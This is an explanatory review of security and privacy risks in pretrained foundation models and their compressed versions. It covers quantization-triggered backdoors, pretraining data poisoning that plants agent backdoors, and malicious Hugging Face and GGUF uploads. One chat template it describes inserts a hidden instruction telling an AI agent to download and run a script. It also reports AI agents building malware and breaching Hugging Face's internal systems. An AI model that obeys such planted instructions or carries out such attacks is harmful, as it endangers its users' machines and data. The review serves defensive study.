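# Security and privacy risks of pretrained foundation models, and how compression changes them

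## What these models are, how they are made smaller, and what can go wrong

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on a broad collection of data and others then reuse for their own tasks. The first stage, pretraining, usually needs no human labels. The developer hides part of each example, has the model predict the missing part, and adjusts the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) to make its next prediction more accurate. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text this way, and after enough predictions its weights hold a good deal of information about grammar, facts and style. Reuse takes less computation than pretraining because the second developer starts from those weights. *A Comprehensive Survey on Pretrained Foundation Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach through text, images and graphs, which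 are sets of nodes with links between them, such as the atoms in a molecule or papers that cite one another.

*A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) uses 18 language models, including BERT, GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, to sort texts by the United Nations development goal they concern. It uses 4-bit copies of the models that would not fit in memory. The image example in *Kilobyte Models* (2026) takes ResNet-50, a network already trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and reuses it on a dataset of pet pictures. Retraining every weight gave 91.4% accuracy, while leaving the weights unchanged and adding a 4-kilobyte file of adjustments gave 88.4%.

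Graphs are harder because they have no common vocabulary, as *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains. Two English texts share words and two photographs share pixels, but a node in a molecule and a node in a citation network carry different kinds of information. The method in *Toward a universal foundation model for graph-structured data* (2026) avoids this problem by using words to describe each node's position and role, which a language model can encode for any graph. The researchers pretrained a model on nine graphs at once, froze it, and fitted a small add-on for each new graph. In *What Makes Graph Unified?* (2026), a model pretrained on four graphs classified nodes in others without further changes to its weights.

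A model built from another model's weights can inherit its faults as well as its abilities. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) defines a derivative as a model that starts from another's weights before any further training, quantization or merging; sharing the same design or code does not count. A flaw in the original weights is therefore present in every derivative at the start. One model can have many derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, where the family tree of one IBM language model includes 146 derivatives. Later training may remove a flaw, but downstream users cannot rely on that. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, cites malicious behaviour that survived both fine-tuning by later users and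 extra safety training.

### Four ways to make a model cheaper

Memory is often the first obstacle to running one of these models. At full precision, meaning the model as its developer released it, each weight takes 16 or 32 bits. Eight billion weights take 16 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each and about 4 GB at 4 bits, which many laptops can hold. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because compression tools usually leave some layers at 16 bits and also store scaling factors. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) measured Llama-3.1-8B at 14.96 GB before compression and 5.40 GB at 4 bits. The uncompressed figure is apparently in binary gigabytes, which makes it about 16 GB in decimal ones.

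**Quantization** is the technique behind that saving. It stores weights in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4, by rounding them to a small set of values. In the general form that Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, give, a weight $x$ becomes

$$\hat{x} = s \cdot \Pi(x/s),$$

where $s$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves its input to the nearest integer that the chosen number of bits can represent. Nobody has to retrain the model. Some methods do need calibration data, a set of sample inputs that guides the rounding: AWQ uses them to find the weights that matter most and protect them, while GPTQ adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each rounding error.

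This example uses a block of four weights to show what rounding discards. The method divides each weight by the largest magnitude in the block, here 0.80, and rounds the result to a multiple of one third.

| Step | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| Divided by 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.325 | −0.75 | 1 |
| Nearest multiple of one third | 0 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 1 |
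| Multiplied back by 0.80 | 0 | 0.267 | −0.533 | 0.80 |

The second weight comes back as 0.267, as would any starting value between about 0.133 and 0.40, because those values land nearest to one third after the division. Many different full-precision models therefore become the same quantized model. Moving the second weight from 0.14 to 0.39 would not change the compressed copy, but moving it from 0.13 to 0.14 would change the stored value from 0 to 0.267. Real 4-bit formats have up to 16 levels where this example has seven, so their intervals are narrower, but they still exist. A publisher could use these intervals to prepare a model that changes its behaviour when a user compresses it.

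**Pruning** removes individual weights or whole layers that rank as unimportant on some measure. Removing a single weight usually means setting it to zero, and in an ordinary file a zero takes up as much room as any other number. When von Rad and colleagues pruned half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the file stayed at 14.96 GB. Response time barely changed, from 955 to 938 milliseconds, when the zeros could fall anywhere, but it dropped to 588 milliseconds when every group of four weights had two zeros, a pattern that Nvidia's chips can exploit. The sample inputs matter here too. Von Rad and colleagues found that a pruned Llama solved 36.9% of a set of school mathematics problems when pruning was calibrated on general web text and 55% when it was calibrated on reasoning problems.

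**Distillation** trains a second model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a teacher that is usually larger. For each input the teacher produces a score $z_i$ for every possible answer, which a setting called the temperature, $T$, turns into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The student computes its own probabilities $q_i$ by the same formula, and training reduces the gap $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the student also learns which wrong answers the teacher rates as most probable. The survey by Zhou and colleagues includes DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller than the language model BERT and keeps 97% of its language comprehension. Distillation can require a lot of computation. Von Rad and colleagues put the training time for two distilled versions of Llama-3.1-8B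 at 120 and 140 hours on large clusters, compared with 10 minutes for GPTQ.

**Adapters** reduce the number of weights that must be trained to adapt a model, but they don't make the model smaller. The developer freezes the base model and trains a small set of extra weights for one task. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it consists of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many. One base model can then serve many tasks, each with its own adapter. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) trained 32 separate adapters of this size for each of its base models, which it loaded at 4 bits. Training adapters on a 4-bit base is a common way to combine two of the four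 techniques.

### Misbehaviour, leakage and who might cause them

Security attacks make a model misbehave. Researchers usually measure how well they work by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model behaves as the attacker intended. Privacy attacks aim to learn something about the model's training data or its users, and they can leave its behaviour unchanged. Theft of the weights doesn't fit neatly into either category. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a privacy attack, but note that the thief often wants the weights in order to mount other attacks. What an attacker can attempt depends mostly on their position relative to the model, and five positions cover most of the known cases.

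An attacker who can supply training data does not need access to the model. Developers gather pretraining data from the public web, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker might buy web domains listed in a published dataset and replace their content. Planting harmful examples in training data to change what a model learns is called poisoning. The aim is often a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, such as a particular phrase in the input.

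Someone who publishes a model can write a backdoor directly into its weights without tampering with the training data. Compression also makes possible a variant called the quantization-conditioned backdoor, which stays inactive at full precision and activates when a user quantizes the model.

A person who can only send queries can still attack a model in several ways. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the model give a wrong answer, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply with a request it learned to refuse. Membership inference determines whether a particular record was in the training data. That alone can do harm if, for example, the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease. Extraction gets the model to reproduce training data exactly or almost exactly. Model extraction is a different attack, which copies the model itself. Model inversion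 reconstructs sensitive features of the data from the model's predictions. Unlearning is one response to such leaks. It changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. Retraining from scratch without the data does this exactly but takes a lot of computation. Methods that adjust the existing weights take less computation but offer weaker guarantees.

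An attacker who shares a server with the model's users may learn about their prompts without breaking into the system. Servers answer faster by keeping a key-value cache of intermediate results for text they have already processed, so an unusually quick reply can show that someone else sent the same text earlier. This is a side channel, a leak through observable features of how a system runs, such as response time or message size.

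Finally, an attacker may get access to the weights by stealing them, tampering with the machine that holds them, or downloading them if the developer has made them public. The attacker can then train away the model's refusals. They can also search for jailbreaks far more efficiently than with queries alone, and Vassilev and colleagues note that jailbreaks from open models sometimes work on closed ones.

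### Whether smaller means safer

All four techniques change the weights, replace them or add to them, and nearly every attack above works on or through the weights. Compressing a model could therefore change what an attacker can do with it or learn from it. The 2023 survey by Zhou and colleagues covers compression and attacks in adjacent subsections, neither of which refers to the other. Subsection 7.2 judges compression by size and task performance, noting for instance that an 8-bit version of BERT is four times smaller with little loss. Subsection 7.3 covers adversarial examples, backdoors and the recovery of private records. Researchers have since done a good deal of work on how compression affects these risks, but *No Free Efficiency* (2026) still describes that work as fragmented across methods, training stages and fields.

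Zhou and colleagues write in subsection 7.3 that larger models, having more parameters, memorize private information more easily and so are more open to attack. They are comparing models that developers trained at different sizes, so this does not show that shrinking a trained model makes it safer. For example, a model with eight billion weights still has eight billion after rounding, and the same data shaped them.

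Lin and colleagues scored models on ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, and compared some that developers had trained small with larger ones that the researchers compressed themselves. A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 63.9%, while Qwen2.5-0.5B, which needs a similar amount of memory at full precision, averaged 51.2%. Lin and colleagues conclude that compressed larger models do better on every dimension, but their privacy figures do not quite support this. The best privacy score in that comparison was 48.6%, from SmolLM2, a model trained small with only 360 million weights. The 4-bit Qwen model scored 40.4%. The privacy tests also measured how a model handles requests involving personal information, not how much of its training data it would reveal.

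The opposite rule, that compression adds risk, has more support. Vassilev and colleagues state that quantized models inherit the weaknesses of the original and gain new ones from rounding error, though they add that the evidence on generative models was still thin in 2025. More recent measurements show changes in both directions. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the term "security drift" for any change in a security property after compression, good or bad. They gave 100 harmful prompts to six models before and after compressing them. At 8 bits, Llama-3.2-1B refused ten prompts it had previously complied with and complied with two it had previously refused. After pruning of 20% of its weights, the same model newly refused ten prompts and newly complied with 14. The measure is crude, since the study counted any reply containing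 a word such as "sorry" or "illegal" as a refusal, but the figures don't suggest that compression shifts refusals consistently in one direction.

It would help if ordinary test scores gave a warning. Von Rad and colleagues checked this across 17 combinations of model and compression method, expressing each score as a percentage of what the uncompressed model achieved. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics scores tended to fall where general performance fell. Safety, which covers resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of misuse, had essentially no correlation with performance (−0.04), and the correlation for privacy (0.33) was not statistically significant. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B include these:

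| Compressed version | Knowledge kept (%) | Safety kept (%) | Privacy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8 | 98.0 | 96.1 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 84.4 | 92.2 |
| Wanda, half the weights pruned | 83.7 | 100.7 | 94.7 |
| Minitron-Depth, distilled | 92.3 | 86.4 | 62.0 |

Results from one model do not carry over to another, either. The pruning method Wanda left Llama's safety score intact, but at the same setting it reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's to 76.7% of its original value. The choice of quantization method can also change a model's safety score while barely affecting its knowledge score. The AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama are both 5.40 GB and score almost the same on knowledge tests, but their safety scores differ by nearly 14 points.

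## Checking a downloaded model for tampering

Many people who run a compressed model download a copy that someone else has already quantized, often as a GGUF file, which contains both the weights and the settings needed to run them. Before using it, they should check who published it, what code it can run, what else is in the package, and whether anyone planted behaviour in the model during training. The last check is by far the hardest, because no known test reliably finds a hidden trigger in a model's weights.

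### Who published it

A familiar name and a high download count are weak evidence that a model is safe. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, copied its description almost word for word, and included a script that downloaded and ran information-stealing software on Windows. When HiddenLayer found it on 7 May 2026, it was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories and had more than 200,000 downloads.

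*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) recommends starting from the developer's own website and following its link to the model, since anyone can put a well-known name on a repository. If the developer offers an official GGUF version, that is the one to use. Otherwise the user has to judge the account that uploaded the file by who runs it, how long it has been active, and whether the uploader explains how they produced the file. One account behind a group of malicious models in November 2026 was new and had created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B.

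A user who has checked one version of a model should keep to that version. Hugging Face gives each revision an identifier. A SHA-256 hash, which is computed from a file's contents, will differ if anyone alters the file. The hash therefore exposes later changes, whether by the publisher or by someone who breaks into the hosting site, but it can't show that the original file was harmless. *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company disclosed in July 2026 that an AI agent system had reached some of its internal databases and service credentials. The company saw no evidence that the intruder had altered public models.

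### What the package can execute

Weights are only numbers, but two common ways of loading them can also run code. First, a repository may include Python files, for instance to define an unusual network design, and a configuration file that points the loading program to them. The widely used Transformers library runs these files if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. Second, many older weight files use pickle, Python's general format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects. Those instructions can call other functions on the computer, so opening the file may be enough to run an attacker's program.

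The security firm JFrog documented an attack on 24 November 2026 that used both routes. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published what looked like a tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. The repository's weight files and Python files both contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys, and its chat template contained a third attempt to run code. The program sent what it stole to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face, so a network monitor would have shown only traffic to a familiar site. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built and uploaded the model. The agent's own machine was the first to run the program, 14 seconds after the upload, and the data it sent back included the agent's keys.

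Five hours later the same account published a second model that contained only code and no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Default settings in current software stop part of this attack. PyTorch, the library that opens most pickle weight files, has blocked files like these by default since version 2.6. Transformers renders chat templates in a restricted environment, which blocks the attack in the template, though some servers render them without that protection. Neither setting helps once a user has agreed to run the Python files, so ThreatRoundup advises reading them first and pinning the revision. It also suggests letting servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which would have blocked the route this program used to send out data.

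Hugging Face scans uploads too, but its pickle scanner relies on a list of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs reports that researchers at Checkmarx, another security firm, found functions that could run code but were not on the list. ReversingLabs also found malicious pickle files that the scanner could not process properly because they were broken. Such a file can still do harm because Python carries out the instructions as it reads them, so the attacker's code may run before Python reaches the damaged part.

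Warnings from these scans are also hard to interpret, because a suspicious file is not necessarily an attack. Protect AI, which partners with Hugging Face to scan the site's library, has identified about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to The Next Web (2026). Those models are roughly 1.3% of the more than four million it examined.

Safetensors, a newer format for weights, avoids the pickle problem because it stores only numbers and a description of their layout. It does not protect against malicious Python files elsewhere in the repository.

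### Chat templates and bytes after the last weight

A GGUF file doesn't use pickle either, but it can still carry an attack in its chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, adding markers for each speaker and any standing instructions. The template runs before every reply, and the text it adds doesn't appear in the chat window, so an attacker who edits it can give the model hidden instructions without changing the weights. Models in other formats have templates too, usually in a separate file.

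An attacker can also hide data after the last weight in a GGUF file. The start of the file lists where each tensor, or block of weights, begins and ends. Software such as llama.cpp and LM Studio reads those blocks and ignores whatever follows, so an attacker can append a complete program without affecting how the model runs. The Safetensors loader, by contrast, rejects a file whose tensors do not fill it exactly.

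*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan for both kinds of attack across all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. Of these, 226,310 held GGUF files, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The scan found five malicious models, all GGUF files that their publishers advertised as uncensored, with 2,428 downloads by the following day. The word "victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong, because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Five is a minimum, since the scan could find only the patterns its author looked for.

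Two of the models, with 1,946 downloads between them, came from an account called Mir2k. Each had a Windows program after the last weight that could steal browser passwords, record the keyboard and screen, and mine cryptocurrency. The template makes the model begin every reply with a line for PowerShell, a Windows command tool. The program starts only if someone runs that line, not when the model loads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates and replaced those templates on 26 November, two to four days later. Anyone who inspected a template on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong, and early downloaders have the hidden program without the line that starts it.

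The account timdedid published the remaining three models, which had 482 downloads and no hidden program. When the user's latest message contains "What is", their template inserts a false system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack works only if the model complies and the agent has permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

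By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, as Cornelißen confirmed through the site's API. A copy of one malicious file, with the same hash, was still available that day on Ollama, another service for sharing local models, as `timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber`. Its page showed 173 downloads. Copies that people have already downloaded remain on their machines.

Virus scanning did little against these files. Cornelißen notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, its malware scan covers only files under 2 GB. A 4-bit copy of a model with eight billion weights is more than twice that size. Mir2k also hid one program by adding about half a megabyte of filler after it, so that a scanner reading only the last few kilobytes would miss it. Mir2k hid the other by compressing it, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises.

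A more reliable check is to use the information at the start of the file to calculate where the last weight ends, then compare that with the file's length. Düzgün's tool gguf-radar does this and also examines the template, without running anything. It can also rebuild the file without the extra bytes. Cornelißen had not tested the tool, which appeared only on 27 November, and advises reading its code before using it. The following table lists each hiding place with a check that would detect tampering there.

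| Where the harm is | What sets it off | What catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Python files in the repository | Loading the model with permission to run them | Reading the code, or refusing permission |
| Pickle weight files | Opening the file | PyTorch 2.6 or later on default settings, or a Safetensors copy |
| Chat template | Any message, or a trigger phrase | Reading the template, or supplying a reviewed one |
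| Bytes after the last weight | A command that extracts and runs them | Comparing the file's length with where its weights end |
| The weights themselves | A trigger in the input | No file check |

### Poisoned pretraining data

A normal model file from an honest publisher can still have a backdoor in its weights if an outsider poisoned the web text that the developer collected for pretraining. One obstacle for the attacker is that the rest of the training data dilutes the poisoned text. Earlier work assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would require an unrealistic number of documents.

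Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a poisoning attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest model's training data had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

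The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured it by perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a share about 20 times smaller had a similar effect. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which offsets the smaller share.

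Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on it.

Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to make models produce gibberish, which is simple to learn and of limited use to an attacker. They did not put these pretrained models through the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. The result may therefore not hold for other behaviours or for finished products. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-weight model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

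In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) provide independent evidence that pretraining poisoning works. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens and reproduced backdoors from earlier research, including one that makes a model repeat its prompt. But they modified 235 million tokens to do it, more than 500 times as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained, so their result doesn't test whether a small fixed number of poisoned documents is enough.

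Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous behaviour survives later training. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's web address. The attacker can replace that script at any time, so one backdoor could serve many purposes. The researchers pretrained three Qwen3 models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poison, and then used only clean data to train each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The models learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally from practice on command-line tasks.

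The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the target company's computers. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

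| Model size (weights) | File path as trigger (%) | Rare string as trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

Counting 32 tries as a success if any one of them works makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single request. If every prompt were equally susceptible, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce the 92.7% figure, and about 0.35% per try would produce the 10.5%. The counting rule is still reasonable for a widely used agent, because an attacker needs only one success. Later training did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the figure was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

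These results come from poisoned documents that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a routine software fix. Hu and colleagues also tried documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant issues the command. The largest model trained on these reached only 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string. The researchers suggest that clean training easily overwrites a learned way of responding but leaves a learned falsehood intact. The more effective documents also look more like ordinary technical writing, which makes them harder for developers to filter out.

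Hu and colleagues used much more poison than the gibberish experiment did. At their document length, 0.1% of the data is about half a million documents. When they used 2,500 documents with the rare-string trigger, the 4-billion-weight model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That was a single training run, and another run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so neither number is precise. Together the two studies suggest that a few hundred documents can plant a simple behaviour, but that a dependable attack on a finished agent takes many more. It is unknown whether that holds for the largest commercial models. Among the sizes Hu and colleagues tested, larger models were more vulnerable.

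Ordinary testing would not have revealed any of this. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean one, and without the trigger the agents issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of tries. Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. The more practical defence is to run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions and require approval for risky commands. The same precautions would stop the instruction in timdedid's chat templates.

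### Backdoor scans on quantized image models

Image models can have backdoors too. In the classic attack, BadNets, the attacker puts a small patch on some of the training images and labels them all as one chosen class. If $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the patch pattern and $m$ is 1 for pixels under the patch and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

$$\tau(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta,$$

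where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The trained model classifies normal images correctly and assigns any image with the patch to the attacker's class. Later attacks blend a faint pattern into the whole image, warp it slightly or use a different trigger for each image.

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers for other systems to use, so a backdoor in one could spread further. Models that match images with text also contain these encoders. If the trigger makes the encoder produce the numbers for a different object, any classifier built on the encoder can inherit the mistake.

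Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, used ordinary image classifiers to test whether defences still work after compression. They planted BadNets backdoors in classifiers for two standard datasets, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and GTSRB, which has German traffic signs. They then ran five defences on full-precision, 8-bit and 4-bit versions:

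- Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that would send every image to a given class, and flags a class for which that patch is unusually small.
- Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look in the network's internal values for a group of examples that stands apart from the rest.
- STRIP blends an input with other images and flags it if the prediction hardly varies, since a trigger tends to override everything else in the picture.
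- Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that are inactive on clean images and might serve the backdoor.

The five defences had a detection rate of only 20% at full precision, and it fell to zero at 8 bits, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. At 4 bits, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time, and Neural Cleanse still detected the one in the traffic-sign model but not the one in the CIFAR-10 model.

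Neural Cleanse worked on models rounded to 4 bits but not on those rounded to 8, which is odd because 4-bit rounding discards more information. The software may explain the difference. Pandey and Ye simulated the 4-bit versions by rounding the weights and then computing at full precision. For the 8-bit versions they used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which is designed for running models and generally doesn't support the gradient calculations that Neural Cleanse uses in its search. The defence may have failed because it could not work on models in that format, rather than because rounding had hidden the backdoor.

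The test was probably also unfair to other defences. Its protocol gives each one the model and a set of clean images. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in a dataset, and STRIP looks for inputs with a trigger, so all three may have had nothing to find at any precision. That would help explain the 20% starting point.

The experiment covers one type of attack on classifiers for two datasets, so it provides little evidence about defences for image encoders, image-text models or language models. The finding that these backdoors survived rounding is firmer, and it means that quantizing a suspect model can't be relied on to clean it. Scans that need gradients should run on the full-precision original. The quantized copy needs its own behaviour tests because some backdoors become active only after quantization. Someone who has only a stranger's GGUF file cannot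 scan the original, which is a good reason to get the full-precision weights from the developer and compress them independently.

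## Measuring what a model reveals about its training data

To tell whether compression changed a model's leakage, a tester must first measure the original. The baseline should come from the full-precision version of the exact model that will be deployed, after any fine-tuning, because further training can change how much a model reveals. The tester then repeats the test on the compressed copy with the same records, prompts and text-generation settings. The tester should save each record's score as well as the average, because compression could expose some records more and others less while the average stays the same.

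### Scores, thresholds and completions

Membership inference gives each record a score and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss, which is low when the model finds the text easy to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens it is

$$\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

and the test labels $x$ a member if $\ell(x)$ falls below the threshold. This works to the extent that training lowers the loss on training records more than on similar text. But a low loss can have other causes: a model easily predicts a list of consecutive numbers that it has never seen. Some tests try to correct for this. Zlib divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, so that repetitive text doesn't look suspicious just for being repetitive. Min-K% scores only the least probable tokens, because a text that is new to the model usually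 contains a few surprising words.

The strongest tests compare the model with others of the same design. In one called LiRA, the tester trains many reference models on random subsets of a pool of data. Some of them learn from a given record and some don't, which gives two distributions of loss for that record. The score is the ratio

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell(x) \mid x \text{ in the training data})}{p(\ell(x) \mid x \text{ not in the training data})},$$

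where $\ell(x)$ is the loss of the model under test. This allows for how hard each record is to predict, but it can mean training tens or hundreds of extra models. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, develop a cheaper test of this kind and extend it to graphs. When a graph model trains on a node, its predictions for nearby nodes change too, so their test adds those changes to the node's own loss. (Other attacks try to recover the links.) They also note a legal reason for running such tests: the European Data Protection Board cites membership inference in its guidance on when a model counts as anonymous.

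In an extraction test, the tester prompts the model with the start of a known passage and checks whether it produces the rest. In the standard version, described in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the prompt is the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data, and the model must reproduce the other 50 exactly. Testers often have the model choose the most probable token at every step, which gives a single yes or no for each passage but misses passages the model would produce only on some tries. If the model produces a passage with probability $q$ on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tries is $1-(1-q)^n$, which is 63% when $q$ is 1% and $n$ is 100.

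The result also depends on the prompt. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, search for the shortest prompt that produces a passage, and count the passage as memorized if that prompt is shorter than the passage. In one example, they instructed Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotations, and it refused a request for one. When they added a few specially chosen tokens to the request, the model produced the quotation word for word. A baseline that uses only ordinary requests can therefore measure how often the model refuses more than how much it has memorized.

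### Rare members and false alarms

Suppose a tester has a million candidate records, of which 1,000 were in the training data ("members"). A test that catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members will flag 100 members and 9,990 non-members. About 1% of the flagged records are therefore members. The table shows how this share changes if the test still catches 10% of members but raises fewer false alarms.

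| False-positive rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Flagged records that are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,990 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 100 | 50% |

Average accuracy does not show any of this. The test in the first row classifies 98.9% of the records correctly, but a test that never flags anything classifies 99.9% correctly. Researchers often avoid this problem by using equal numbers of members and non-members, but then the tests in all three rows score about 55%, even though the last is far more dangerous than the first.

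A common alternative is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. But the AUC covers every threshold, including many that no attacker would use. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, attacked one model after its first and second passes through the same data. The AUC rose from 0.628 to 0.744, but at very low false-positive rates the attack identified fewer members after the second pass.

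The true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.01%, is therefore the figure to report, along with the AUC. Measuring it requires a large set of non-members. At 0.01%, a tester with 10,000 non-members would expect only one false alarm, too few to set a threshold by. Published benchmarks often use 1% or 5% instead, and at 5% the example above would produce 49,950 false alarms.

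### Whether membership inference works on language models

Early studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 for large language models, but much of that success came from badly matched test sets. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a classifier that caught 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate using only word counts, without consulting the language model. The classifier was distinguishing old articles from new ones. Removing duplicates can also create a mismatch if the tester filters the non-members against the training data but applies no equivalent filter to the members.

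Wang and colleagues avoid this by using models whose developers published intermediate versions and the order of the training data. They take one version from partway through training and treat the data used before that point as members and the data used after it as non-members. Because the developers shuffled the data, the two sets should differ only in whether the model has seen them. None of six published attacks had an AUC significantly above 0.5 on five open models from the Pythia family, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One attack caught 2.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate on the smallest model. On the largest it caught 0.6%, below the 1% expected by chance, so the first result may be luck.

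*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) also used carefully matched test sets, but its results were less negative. It tested 18 attacks on the open OLMo 2 models, which have 1 to 32 billion weights. Members and non-members had similar vocabulary and, where this could be checked, similar dates and quality. The best attacks, including Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, reached an average AUC of 0.68.

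The scores behind that average varied widely with the kind of data. Among the more effective attacks, the AUC was 0.50 on academic papers and 0.62 on general web pages, but 0.88 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems written for training and testing models. A version of GSM8K with worked solutions reached 0.90. Web pages about mathematics scored only 0.57, so the subject doesn't explain the high scores on GSM8K.

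Shi and colleagues also measured the effect of poor matching by choosing the members at random instead. This changed one attack's AUC by as much as 0.42. On web mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss test by 0.29 but lowered that of Zlib by 0.31, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct an old result for bad matching.

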